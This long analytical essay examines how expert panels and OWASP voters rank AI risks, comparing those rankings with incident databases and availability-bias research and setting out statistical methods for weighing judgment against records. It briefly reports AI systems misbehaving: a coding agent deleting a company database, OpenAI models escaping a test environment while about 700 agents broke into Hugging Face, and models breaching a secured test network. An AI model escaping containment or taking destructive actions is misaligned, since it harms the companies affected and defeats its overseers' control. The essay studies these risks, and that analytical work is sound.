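If this kind of bias affected every field equally, it would raise the probabilities more than it would change the ranking. It is therefore a bigger problem for the claim about 18 risks than for the top five.

The mean also hides disagreement. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. Suppose eight of ten experts say 5% and two say 85%. The mean is 21%, close to the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities, but the median is 5%. Publishing both would show how much a worried minority had raised the mean.

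### What counted as a catastrophe?

The word "catastrophic" covered a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion and irreversible authoritarian rule. The researchers point out that these may not be equally bad. After testing the scale on six experts, they raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The increase left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one panel member asked where to put them.

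It is also unclear whether experts should have judged the worst single event or the total over five years. Suppose scammers take $20,000 from each of 100,000 people. Each loss is "minor", but the total of $2 billion is "severe". The two readings differ by two levels, which is 40 times the gap between first and fifth place in the ranking.

Some experts clearly added up losses across many people. One wrote that AI scams already exceeded a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion spread over five years. Another calculated that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100 billion in a year without work, and objected that this would count as catastrophic harm even in a future that was good for society overall.

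The fraud score suggests that the panel as a whole did not add up losses in this way. The $632 million that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 for investment fraud involving AI is already "severe" as a total. An expert who expected similar losses to continue and added them up should have given fraud a score of at least 4. Fraud was outside the top five, so its mean was at most 3.44. Most experts probably had single events in mind, used a mixture of the two readings, or underestimated the losses.

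Low thresholds may explain why the leading scores are so close. One death or a $1 million loss anywhere in the world is enough for "substantial", the third of five levels. An expert on competitive dynamics gave no points to minor harm because chatbots had already been linked to suicides. If most risks start at level 3, experts have only two higher levels to tell them apart.

Experts also had to decide which harms to blame on AI. One gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that is less accurate for some patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance won't cover. Whether AI caused those deaths depends on what would have happened without it, and the survey didn't specify what experts should assume about that.

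### Did the experts change the ranking?

The panel used the version of Delphi with the better experimental support, in which members see reasons as well as numbers. Between rounds, the researchers showed them histograms of the group's ratings, anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments, at least some of them written by AI. One summary quoted the view that harm comes from human values built into a model and not from goals of its own. An expert criticised this view, arguing that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while working through its checklist is pursuing a goal that conflicts with a human one.

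Some panel members changed their minds. One updated the score for competitive dynamics after reading others' comments, reasoning that developers who cut corners on safety could cause severe accidents. That risk tied for first place. Another member kept an earlier judgment that environmental harm would be limited in well-run companies.

These comments show how individuals reasoned, but not how much the overall ranking changed. Saeri and colleagues published their data, but their paper reports only the final severity scores. A fair measure of the change would compare the first and last answers of only the 214 people who finished. The researchers also pre-filled the later forms with each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave an answer unchanged. Stable ranks would therefore be only weak evidence that experts had considered the feedback and rejected it.

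The scores were so close that small revisions could easily have changed which risk ranked first. If the final scores from the 68 experts who rated competitive dynamics had averaged 0.05 points lower, that risk would have tied with false information in fourth place.

### Are the probabilities higher than other forecasts?

The panel's estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is far higher than those from forecasting tournaments, which range from 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but the panel defined catastrophe much more broadly. The tournaments required about 800 million deaths. The panel required about 1 million, and also counted a financial loss or the collapse of democracy without any deaths.

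Both sets of figures could be right. If the chance of a catastrophe is 21.5% under the panel's definition and 0.35% under the tournament's, about one in 60 catastrophes that meet the panel's definition would be large enough to meet the tournament's. That is plausible, especially if most catastrophes under the panel's definition are financial.

Saeri and colleagues also say their results are broadly consistent, within a factor of ten, with forecasts on forecasting platforms. They cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is a loose check because Metaculus set a far lower threshold for deaths and a higher one for money than the study did, and a factor of ten around 21.5% allows anything from about 2% to 100%.

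The researchers chose specialists because they wanted detailed knowledge of 24 subjects, and they acknowledge that people with forecasting records might be better calibrated. The specialists could have overstated the probabilities and still ranked the risks in the right order, so the tournament comparison doesn't settle whether the ranking is sound.

### The panel's ranking and recorded incidents

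MIT's tracker sorts incidents into the same 24 categories that the panel rated, so the two can be compared directly. The AI Incident Database publishes a version of this classification covering 988 incidents, with counts for the five largest types of risk and the five largest domains. If each incident has one type, subtracting the published type counts from a domain's total limits how many incidents its other types can have. For example, the malicious use domain has 283 incidents, of which 193 are fraud and 84 are disinformation, leaving six for weapons and cyberattacks combined.

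| Risk | Incidents out of 988 | Panel's rank for severity |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 253 | Outside the top five |
| Fraud and scams | 193 | Outside the top five |
| Unfair discrimination | 115 | Outside the top five |
| False information | 105 | 5 |
| Disinformation and surveillance at scale | 84 | Outside the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 6 | Joint 1 |
| Dangerous capabilities | At most 8 | Joint 1 |
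| Competitive dynamics | At most 40 | Joint 1 |
| Power centralisation | At most 40 | 4 |

The limit of 40 for the last two covers all social, environmental and human-computer interaction risks combined, so their real counts are probably much lower. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows no more than three social and environmental incidents in any year from 2015 to 2025.

False information is the only risk in both the panel's top five and the five most frequent in the incident record. Two lists of five drawn at random from 24 risks would share one entry on average, so the panel's top five matches the most frequent incidents no better than chance.

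Spearman's rho is harder to determine because Saeri and colleagues give exact scores for only the top five risks and show the rest in charts. Among the nine risks in the table, rho is at most -0.6. That figure is misleading because the table includes only risks that lead one list or the other, which almost guarantees a negative number. If the two lists agreed perfectly on the other 15 risks, rho for all 24 could be as high as 0.92. The available figures show a clear disagreement at the top but don't determine how well the full rankings match.

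Later versions of the tracker show the same pattern. In one, fraud made up 329 of the 426 malicious-use incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. The MIT AI Risk Repository also reports that fraud's share of all incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share for lack of capability or robustness fell.

Fraud has about 32 times as many records as weapons and cyberattacks, probably in part because AI use is easier to detect in fraud. A fake video of a celebrity is visibly the work of AI, while a company that finds malicious software on its network may never learn whether AI helped write it. Several panel members believed AI-assisted attacks were already common and expensive. But for undetected AI use alone to explain the gap, a scam would have to be at least 32 times as likely as a cyberattack to enter the database, which is possible, but nobody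 has measured the difference.

### How closely should a forecast match past incidents?

Even a perfect forecast of severity might not match a count of incidents. The panel judged how bad the harm from each risk might get, while a small billing error and a fatal crash each add one to the count. If the experts mostly judged the severity of single events, a thousand more scams would not change the correct score for fraud.

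Rare disasters may be missing from the incident record because they have not happened yet. If the panel is right that weapons and cyberattacks have a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe in five years, and the risk is the same every year, the annual chance is about 4.6% and the chance of seeing no catastrophe in any three-year period is 87%. The lack of a catastrophe in the last three years would therefore be only weak evidence against the forecast.

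Experts also expected AI to become more capable. One predicted that by 2030 leading models would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, which would let a misaligned system carry out long, sophisticated attacks on infrastructure. Past incidents involved weaker systems, so they can't show whether that reasoning is correct.

The categories cause another mismatch because competitive dynamics and governance failure are causes, while reporters usually describe results. If a company rushes out a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, the incident will probably appear in the tracker under false information or lack of robustness. An expert could reasonably count the same harm under competitive dynamics. OWASP's records of prompt injection may have a similar problem.

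Past incidents should matter more for the lower levels of the scale. If experts give a risk a high chance of causing at least one death or a $1 million loss, and AI use is growing, there should usually be earlier cases. They also shouldn't give a high probability of negligible harm to a category with many recorded deaths.

A fairer test would compare the panel's scores with the severity of recorded incidents instead of their number. The tracker's charts let readers select severe and catastrophic cases by type of risk, and both the tracker and the panel rate severity for ten kinds of harm. But the test would depend on the tracker's severity labels, and even two trained reviewers agreed poorly on those. The MIT AI Risk Repository advises readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative, because reporting is voluntary and some labels are wrong.

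### Why did two groups of experts disagree about misinformation?

The panel put false information among its five most severe risks, while the practitioners who voted on OWASP's 2026 list put misinformation near the bottom. The two groups answered different questions, so these results don't directly contradict each other.

| | The 272-expert panel | OWASP's voters |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How likely is each level of harm in the next five years? | Which risks matter most? |
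| Harm considered | Any harm to people, organisations or society | Security risks to applications built on language models |
| Alternatives | 23 other risks, from job losses to weapons | Mostly weaknesses that attackers can exploit |
| Who rated misinformation | 71 people who claimed expertise in it | Security practitioners in general |
| Form of the answer | Separate probabilities for each risk | A vote in which risks compete |

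OWASP describes its list as a guide to critical security risks for applications powered by language models. A voter could believe that false answers will greatly damage society and still rank them low on such a list. The panel's members didn't have to rank risks against each other, so they could give one a high score without lowering another's.

The panel's definition of false information overlaps with OWASP's more than their questions do. In the panel's survey, false information meant AI systems inadvertently producing or spreading incorrect or deceptive information, which can harm people who act on it. OWASP's 2026 definition, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, covers false or unsupported output that seems credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an AI agent. Both definitions cover a case where a patient follows bad medical advice from a chatbot.

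Some panel members commented on harms outside the definition of false information. One cited scams, pandemic misinformation and viral posts that might lead to tariffs. Another blamed false information for keeping fascist governments in power. Many of these examples involve deliberate deception, which the survey listed separately under fraud and disinformation. If many experts included deception in their ratings, the 3.44 score overstates the danger from unintentional errors by AI systems. Another member doubted that AI would add as much harm as people expect, because the public already accepts misinformation from other sources.

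The raters' professions may explain much of the remaining difference. Misinformation specialists rated misinformation in the panel, while OWASP's voters mostly work to stop attackers. Those voters put prompt injection first. It would fall under the panel's category of AI security vulnerabilities, which didn't reach the panel's top five, although 103 people with expertise in it were available to rate it. So the groups differ on security as well as misinformation, and in both cases OWASP's voters favoured the security problems they work to prevent.

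Incident records give some support to the panel's higher rating. False information ranks fourth in the database's count, and misinformation is also near the top in OWASP's own records. Invicti quotes OWASP's document as concluding that this failure "lands more often than the vote assumes". But voters weren't asked about frequency. ReversingLabs says practitioners weighed in on "what matters most", so a voter may have known that false answers were common and considered most of them easy to fix.

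Invicti suggests that voters had older uses of language models in mind. But the panel's definition mentions only people acting on false beliefs, so greater attention to agents can't fully explain the panel's high rating. The broader range of harms and the choice of raters are more likely reasons.

Researchers could find out how much the groups really disagree by asking both to estimate the same thing, such as how much companies using AI assistants will lose in total over the next year to false output and to prompt injection. If the answers were similar, the conflict would have come from the different questions the groups were asked before. If security practitioners still gave much lower figures for false output, researchers could compare both groups' estimates with the companies' actual losses.

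## Do experts rank what is memorable?

The MIT panel and OWASP's voters both gave high ranks to risks with few recorded incidents. They may have good reasons, but they may also be affected by availability bias, the tendency to judge an event more frequent or likely because examples come easily to mind. A risk's salience, meaning its prominence in news, professional talk and memory, can rise even if the risk does no more harm than before.

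### How availability works

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. For each letter, the median estimate was that it came first twice as often as third. Paying people for accuracy made no difference. It is easier to think of words that start with K than of words with K in third place, and people apparently took this ease as a sign of frequency.

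In another experiment, people listened to a list with 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. Of the 99 listeners who judged which sex had more names, 80 chose the one with the famous names. Other listeners wrote down the names they remembered, averaging 12.3 famous names and 8.4 less famous ones.

These experiments show that memory can mislead people, but not how often it does. The researchers deliberately chose consonants that are more common in third place than in first, so that the easy answer, "first", would be wrong. Only eight consonants fit that pattern in the word count they used, so "first" would have been correct for most. Tversky and Kahneman also stress that frequent events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. An expert who remembers many data leaks may remember them because there have been many.

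### Causes of death and newspaper coverage

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues tested this on real dangers in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978). They told 39 people that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, then asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. They also counted the deaths reported in a local newspaper on 184 days of 1975. The table shows eight of the causes, with the geometric mean of the estimates for each.

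| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Deaths reported in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 0 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 4 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 49 |

People overestimated most of the rare causes of death and underestimated most of the common ones. They also gave higher estimates to dramatic causes than to less dramatic ones with similar death tolls. Suicide killed more people than homicide, but the newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides, and the group thought homicide was more common.

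The estimates still put the eight causes in almost the right order (Spearman's rho = 0.95) because the true figures are so far apart. The order is much worse when the true figures are close. Nine of the causes people estimated killed between 14,555 (leukaemia) and 95,120 (stomach cancer) a year, and for those nine, rho is only 0.33. Diabetes was the third deadliest of the nine but received the lowest estimate. Availability could therefore easily disturb the order of a top ten, since voters have already removed the candidates that seem least important.

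Combs and Slovic (1979) examined two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the newspapers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. Diseases also killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about diseases.

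People's estimates had a correlation of about 0.70 with the number of deaths in the newspapers. This could simply mean that both follow the true death toll, so the researchers calculated a partial correlation, which holds the true toll constant:

partial correlation = (EN - ED × ND) / sqrt((1 - ED²)(1 - ND²))

Suppose people's estimates of deaths have a correlation of 0.70 with news coverage and 0.90 with actual deaths, and news coverage has a correlation of 0.38 with actual deaths. The partial correlation between estimates and news coverage, controlling for actual deaths, is then 0.89. The actual partial correlations were 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other, so when people misjudged a cause of death, their errors closely followed the newspapers' coverage.

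This doesn't prove that newspapers caused the errors. Slovic and colleagues point out that public opinion also influences what journalists cover. Journalists might cover tornadoes because they are dramatic, and people might remember them for the same reason, even if they never read about one.

News coverage of causes of death has remained uneven. According to the World Economic Forum's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2019), violent deaths made up over two-thirds of this coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*, but under 3% of US deaths. FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) describes a similar mismatch at the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News.

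Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to help. Lichtenstein and colleagues explained it to 29 people and asked them to improve on earlier answers to 19 badly misjudged comparisons. On average, about 54% of them gave a better answer, compared with 52% of a group that received no explanation. A reminder at the top of a ballot probably wouldn't help much either.

### Are experts immune?

The best-known evidence in favour of experts comes from *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 study by Slovic's group. Experts and three groups of lay people rated the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. For the 25 that had estimates of annual deaths, experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with those estimates, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. Lay people's ratings, unlike experts', also depended on how much dread a risk inspired.

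The experts may have scored so well because they took "risk" to mean deaths per year. A layperson could know that nuclear power killed few people in a typical year and still rate it as very risky because of what one accident might do. In addition, technical specialists calculated some of the death figures. If the panel's experts shared those specialists' assumptions about nuclear power, their ratings would match the figures even if both were wrong.

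*Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine studies that compared experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the experts also differed from the public in social background, which affects how people judge risk. The studies therefore don't establish whether experts are more accurate than the public.

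In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) ran a fairer comparison. They asked insurance underwriters and students to estimate the frequency of life-threatening events, without using the word "risk". The underwriters did slightly better on several measures. Both groups overestimated the chance of dying from these events but ranked them fairly accurately.

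Experience improves judgment mainly when people find out how their predictions turned out. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) contrasts weather forecasters, who get detailed feedback and have good reason to use it, with blackjack dealers. The dealers saw thousands of hands a week but were no better than lay people at judging how often certain hands occur, perhaps because they had no reason to pay attention.

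Security staff may get less useful feedback than either group. They see what happens at their company but know about other companies mostly from reports and conversations, which over-represent interesting cases. Their actions also change the outcome. Wright and colleagues give the example of a waiter who expects a customer to tip badly, provides poor service and gets a poor tip. Security teams can instead prevent the outcome they expect. A team that expects prompt injection and blocks it never learns how much damage the attacks would have done.

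### The World Economic Forum's yearly survey

The World Economic Forum surveys people in business, government and universities every year for its *Global Risks Report*. In the 2015 edition, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, respondents ranked infectious disease second for impact. In the 2020 edition, published in January just before most countries had noticed the new coronavirus, it ranked tenth for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood. A year later, it ranked first for impact and fourth for likelihood.

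The rise after Ebola, the fall, and the second rise after COVID-19 resemble the pattern Slovic and colleagues report for earthquake insurance, where purchases jump after an earthquake and then decline as memories fade.

Experts can also have good reason to rate a risk higher after an event, because the event is evidence about how likely such events are. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of a pandemic is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year, which averages 3%. If a pandemic happens the next year, the expert should raise that average to about 4.3%. After ten more years without a pandemic, it should fall only to about 4.1%. A quick return to the old estimate would suggest that the memory had faded, unless the world had become better prepared.

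Even a fall from second to tenth isn't clear evidence of fading memory, because a risk can drop in a ranking when others rise, and climate and environmental risks took several of the top places in 2020. The low rank before COVID-19 also doesn't prove that the respondents were careless, since an unlikely event can happen the year after someone correctly calls it unlikely. Anyone who looks back over many years of rankings, with dozens of risks in each, can find a disaster that experts ranked too low. To show bias, researchers would have to count the successes and false alarms as well.

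In the 2026 edition, respondents ranked adverse outcomes of AI 30th for severity over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. If they had simply ranked what was in the news, AI should have been high on both lists. But the two-year rank may understate their concern, because misinformation and cyber insecurity were separate entries, ranked second and sixth, and some respondents probably counted AI's near-term harms under those.

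### What the MIT panel worried about

Each member of the MIT panel rated the severity of risks in their own fields and also chose three of the 24 risks as their top concerns for the next five years. Saeri and colleagues report that 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralisation, 22.1% disinformation, 21.6% loss of a shared reality, and 21.6% dangerous capabilities. Three of these five were also in the top five for severity.

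Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have chosen risks outside their own field because those risks are salient. Overreliance may be especially salient because almost every AI expert has seen people trust a chatbot too much, while few have seen anyone use AI to build a weapon.

Their alternative explanation is that experts cared about harms that the severity scale didn't fully capture. Overreliance might gradually weaken people's skills and independence without causing countable deaths or clear financial losses. An expert could reasonably worry about that and still give overreliance a low severity score.

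Availability could also have distorted the severity scores. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the scale's thresholds than a slow social change doing so. If they do, overreliance's rank of 20th might be the less accurate of the two.

Researchers could test the salience explanation by comparing how often experts who rated the severity of overreliance picked it with how often the other experts did. If salience outside their own fields explains the result, the non-specialists should have picked overreliance unusually often. If both groups picked it about equally often, the severity scale would be a more likely explanation. Specialists often worry most about their own subject, so researchers would have to compare the difference between the groups with the same difference for other risks.

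General news coverage can't explain the whole severity ranking, because experts who ranked risks only by their news coverage would have put fraud near the top. Films, professional debates and warnings from AI companies could still have made large disasters easier to imagine.

### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about serious dangers from AI, and industry leaders called for slower development. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) describes AI risk as having "gone mainstream" within a couple of weeks. If experts rank what is memorable, surveys taken afterwards should show a sharp rise in fear of losing control of AI.

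A rise in estimates would be hard to interpret because new evidence appeared at about the same time. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that the warnings followed newly disclosed cyberattacks carried out by AI systems without human direction. In one, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, and about 700 AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had removed safeguards for the test, so the attack doesn't show how often its ordinary products would behave this way. The attack would still be a sensible reason to raise an estimate.

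Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that the media hype about existential risk is "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening". That may be true, but checking it requires an estimate of the likelihood, which experts disagree about.

Earlier, molecular biologists had a similar experience when they raised the remote possibility that recombinant DNA research could create dangerous organisms. The public debate grew heated, and frightening scenarios received the most publicity. Slovic and colleagues use the case to argue that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence shows. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the dangers the biologists described were hypothetical, while the AI warnings followed real attacks.

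In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. One survey can't show whether the warnings changed anyone's mind, since many of the researchers may have held this view for years. The MIT panel chose its top concerns in late 2025, before the warnings, but its members answered a different question. The MIT team could measure any change directly by asking the same people to choose their top three again.

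### Profession, sales and earlier lists

Experts' jobs affect both what they remember and what they consider part of the problem. A security engineer who works on attacks every day will easily recall examples of them. But the same engineer might rank misinformation low just because someone else in the company handles it. Researchers could separate these effects by asking engineers to estimate how often each harm happens before ranking them. If the engineers' estimates for misinformation were accurate but they still ranked it low, memory wouldn't explain the low ranking.

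Commercial interests could produce a similar pattern. Several sponsors of OWASP's 2025 list sell protection for AI systems, and a company that sells filters for prompt injection benefits when that risk ranks first. But its employees may also see more attacks than other voters do, so they could rank the risk high because they are better informed.

OWASP could publish separate results for voters whose employers sell a remedy for one of the listed risks and for all other voters. If the two groups ranked the risks similarly, commercial interest would be an unlikely explanation for the ranking. If their rankings differed, researchers would still need data on later losses to tell which was more accurate.

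The MIT study's core researchers declare no competing interests, but some panel members may work for organisations with a stake in AI. Saeri and colleagues argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting only totals limits the influence of those interests. Anonymity prevents panel members from gaining publicity through their answers, but those answers can still reflect beliefs they formed at work.

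AI companies might also benefit from some warnings. The Clark Center Forum notes that cynics see a reason for leading AI companies to emphasise the power of their technology before selling shares to the public. The motive is plausible, but it doesn't make the warnings false, and warnings of disaster could lead to stricter regulation.

Earlier lists can influence voters by determining which risks they think about. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start and estimated how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief, so its figure for "other" should have risen to 46.8%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience were almost as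 insensitive to the missing branches.

OWASP's voters face a similar problem, because the 2025 edition began with a vote on the entries from the previous list. Members could propose new risks, but a risk that nobody wrote up would have had little chance of being included. The same ten or so entries can therefore stay on the list from one edition to the next partly because voters keep seeing them.

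Seeing an old ranking may have less effect on the order of the risks that remain. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave one group a starting figure of 50,000 deaths a year from motor vehicle accidents and a second group a figure of 1,000 from electrocution. The second group's estimates were lower for 34 of the 41 causes, but the order hardly changed, and the two groups' estimates had a correlation of 0.98 on a logarithmic scale. Voters could copy a published ranking more easily, though, because it gives them the order itself.

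Prompt injection has consistently ranked first, which could be because voters copy earlier rankings, because the danger has stayed high, or both. OWASP could estimate how much voters copy by showing last year's ranking to a random half of them and listing the candidates in random order for everyone. If prompt injection won by a similar margin in both halves, seeing the old ranking on the ballot would not explain its position. But most voters will already know the old ranking, so the experiment would probably underestimate the ranking's influence.

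### A study that could separate salience from sound judgment

To test whether publicity affects expert rankings, researchers would need to survey the same experts about the same risks every six months, using fixed definitions and a clear criterion, such as expected harm over the next year. For each risk, they would record how much its rank, the volume of news about it and the number of incidents had changed since the last survey. The partial correlation between changes in rank and changes in news volume, controlling for changes in the number of incidents, would then show whether experts respond to publicity beyond what the incidents can explain.

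Suppose rises in rank have a correlation of 0.6 with news and 0.5 with incidents, and the correlation between news and incidents is 0.7. The partial correlation between rises in rank and news, controlling for incidents, is then 0.40. With 24 risks and one pair of surveys, it would have to reach about 0.41 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so it could be due to chance. Five surveys would provide 96 changes in rank and lower the threshold to about 0.2, or somewhat more because changes in the same risk are related.

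The incident counts should come from sources that don't depend on news, such as fraud complaints, insurance claims and the crash reports that US regulators require for automated vehicles, though these cover only some of the risks. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both depend on news, so holding their counts constant would hide some of the effect of salience. Researchers should also measure coverage in the trade press and at security conferences, since practitioners may pay more attention to those than to newspapers.

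The two explanations predict different results:

| What happens | Sound judgment | Salience |
|---|---|---|
| News increases but incidents and other evidence don't | Rank stays the same | Rank rises |
| Incidents increase but receive little coverage | Rank rises if experts can see the data | Rank stays about the same |
| News fades but the danger remains | Rank stays the same or falls slowly | Rank falls quickly |

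News can contain evidence that isn't in the incident counts, such as a test in which an AI system behaves dangerously, so a positive partial correlation would not prove bias. Researchers could compare similar incidents that received different amounts of coverage for unrelated reasons, for example because one happened during an election. If experts raised a risk's rank more after the incident with more coverage, the difference would be hard to justify as sound judgment.

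Another check would be to compare the ranking with later harm. If the risks that rose in the ranking with publicity went on to cause more harm than would be expected from their past incident counts, the experts had learned something useful from the news. If they caused no more harm than other risks with similar counts, publicity had probably distorted the ranking.

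## How should expert judgment and incident data be combined?

An organisation deciding what to fix this year often has both an expert estimate and some incident records, and must decide how much weight to give each. If the risk is common, a simple statistical rule sets the weights once someone has measured how reliable the experts are. The records add very little for a risk that has never caused a recorded event, so the organisation needs other ways to check the experts.

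### Common risks

Suppose experts expect L incidents a year, and their view is worth as much as T years of incident data. If n incidents then happen in t years, the updated estimate is:

incidents a year = (L × T + n) / (T + t)

The rule treats experts who expect L incidents a year as if they had already watched for T years and counted L × T incidents. Suppose they expect 40 incidents a year, their view counts as three years of data, and only eight incidents occur in the next year. The estimate becomes (40 × 3 + 8) / (3 + 1), or 32 incidents a year.

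If an expert vote is worth T years of incident data and there are t years of records, the vote's share of the weight is T / (T + t). A 75/25 split between a vote and one year of records, like OWASP's in 2026, therefore treats the vote as worth three years of data. The vote's share should shrink as records accumulate. After nine years, the same vote should have only 25% of the weight, and an organisation that still used 75/25 would be treating it as worth 27 years of data.

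Nuclear engineers use the same rule. A worked example from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, estimates how often a power plant loses its outside electricity supply. The industry-wide estimate was 0.036 times a year. The plant had lost that supply once in 9.2 years, which raised the estimate to 0.049. These figures imply that the industry estimate had the same weight as about 42 years of the plant's own experience. The weight depended on the estimate's uncertainty, so a 90% range narrower than 0.0046 to 0.092 times a year would have increased it.

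OWASP's leaders did not base their weights on measurements of the voters' accuracy. Giving expert judgment as much weight as three years of incident data sets a demanding standard for accuracy. If incidents happen independently, experts who expect 40 a year and deserve that much weight should typically miss the next year's count by about seven. A count of eight would be very surprising, so an analyst should find out whether the experts were overconfident or the records incomplete before accepting the combined estimate of 32. If the experts typically miss by 20, their view is worth about six weeks of data, and the combined estimate falls to 11.

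The rule also assumes that the experts haven't already used the new records. If they read about the eight incidents and lowered their estimate before voting, adding the records counts the same evidence twice.

### Why the rule doesn't work for ranks

A rank leaves out how far apart two risks are. In this invented example, the experts' view is again worth three years of data:

| Risk | Experts expect | Recorded in one year | Updated estimate |
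|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Scams | 38 | 100 | 53.5 |

The updated rates put scams first, but averaging the ranks, with 75% weight on the experts and 25% on the incident records, puts data leaks first (1.25 against 1.75). It would do so even if there had been 10,000 scams, because with only two risks the records can never change the experts' order at these weights. The records have more influence in longer lists, but averaging ranks still ignores the size of the gaps between risks. To update rates instead, OWASP would have to ask voters how many incidents they expect.

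### Correcting for missing records

If only a share r of incidents reaches the database, t years of records contain less information than t years of complete data. The rule becomes:

incidents a year = (L × T + n) / (T + r × t)

With the same 40 expected incidents and eight records, the answer depends on r:

| Share of incidents recorded | Estimated incidents a year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 32 |
| 50% | 36.6 |
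| 20% | 40 |
| 2% | 42.4 |

If one incident in five is recorded, the experts' estimate of 40 incidents implies eight records, which is exactly the number observed. If only 2% are recorded, a year of records carries about as much information as a week of complete data and hardly changes the estimate. Dividing eight by 2% to get 400 incidents, then giving that figure the usual quarter of the weight, would raise the estimate to 130, which places far too much trust in eight records.

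Researchers rarely know r, the share of incidents that get recorded, and they can't learn it from more years of the same records. Eight records a year could come from 16 incidents or from 400. To estimate r, they need an outside source, such as a survey of victims.

### Risks with no recorded events

The MIT panel gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in five years. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year if the risk is constant. To rule out that rate at 95% confidence, researchers need a quiet period so long that it would have only a 5% chance of happening if the rate were right:

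0.9^(N/5) = 0.05, so N is about 142 years

The panel's forecast period ends in September 2030. Even if its 10% estimate is correct, there is a 90% chance that five years will pass without an event. If the panel's estimate is given the same weight as 20 years of data, five years without an event would lower it only from 2.1% to 1.7% a year. The experts' opinion would still have most of the influence on the result, whether or not it was accurate.

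Researchers can test a set of forecasts sooner than a single forecast. If 18 independent risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of no catastrophe in that time is 0.9^18, or 15%. A sceptic who gives each risk 1% would put it at 83%, so five years without a catastrophe would favour the sceptic by about 5.6 to one. Just under eight years without one would be enough to reject the panel's figures at 95% confidence.

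But Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess this joint probability and that catastrophes are likely to be correlated. In the extreme case, where all 18 happen together or not at all, the chance of five years without any of them is 90% by the panel's figures and 99% by the sceptic's, so five such years would be very weak evidence for either side. The MIT team could avoid guessing at the correlation by also asking experts how likely it is that none of the 24 risks causes a catastrophe by September 2030.

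### When AI abilities change

All these calculations assume that next year's systems will be about as dangerous as last year's. For cyberattacks, that assumption failed within months. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

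A count of GPT-5.6 Sol's break-ins would have been zero, which would have been useless for predicting what the next models could do. Even steady progress quickly makes old counts outdated. *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense* reports an institute's estimate from early 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling about every five months, which is more than fivefold growth in a year.

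Giving older data less weight is a partial remedy. Suppose a risk caused 4, 8 and 16 incidents in three successive years. The plain average is 9.3. If each year counts half as much as the one after it, the average rises to 12. That is still below the latest count, and it will be even further below the next one if the trend continues. When a model crosses a capability threshold that no earlier model could, the analyst should exclude the zero counts from earlier years altogether.

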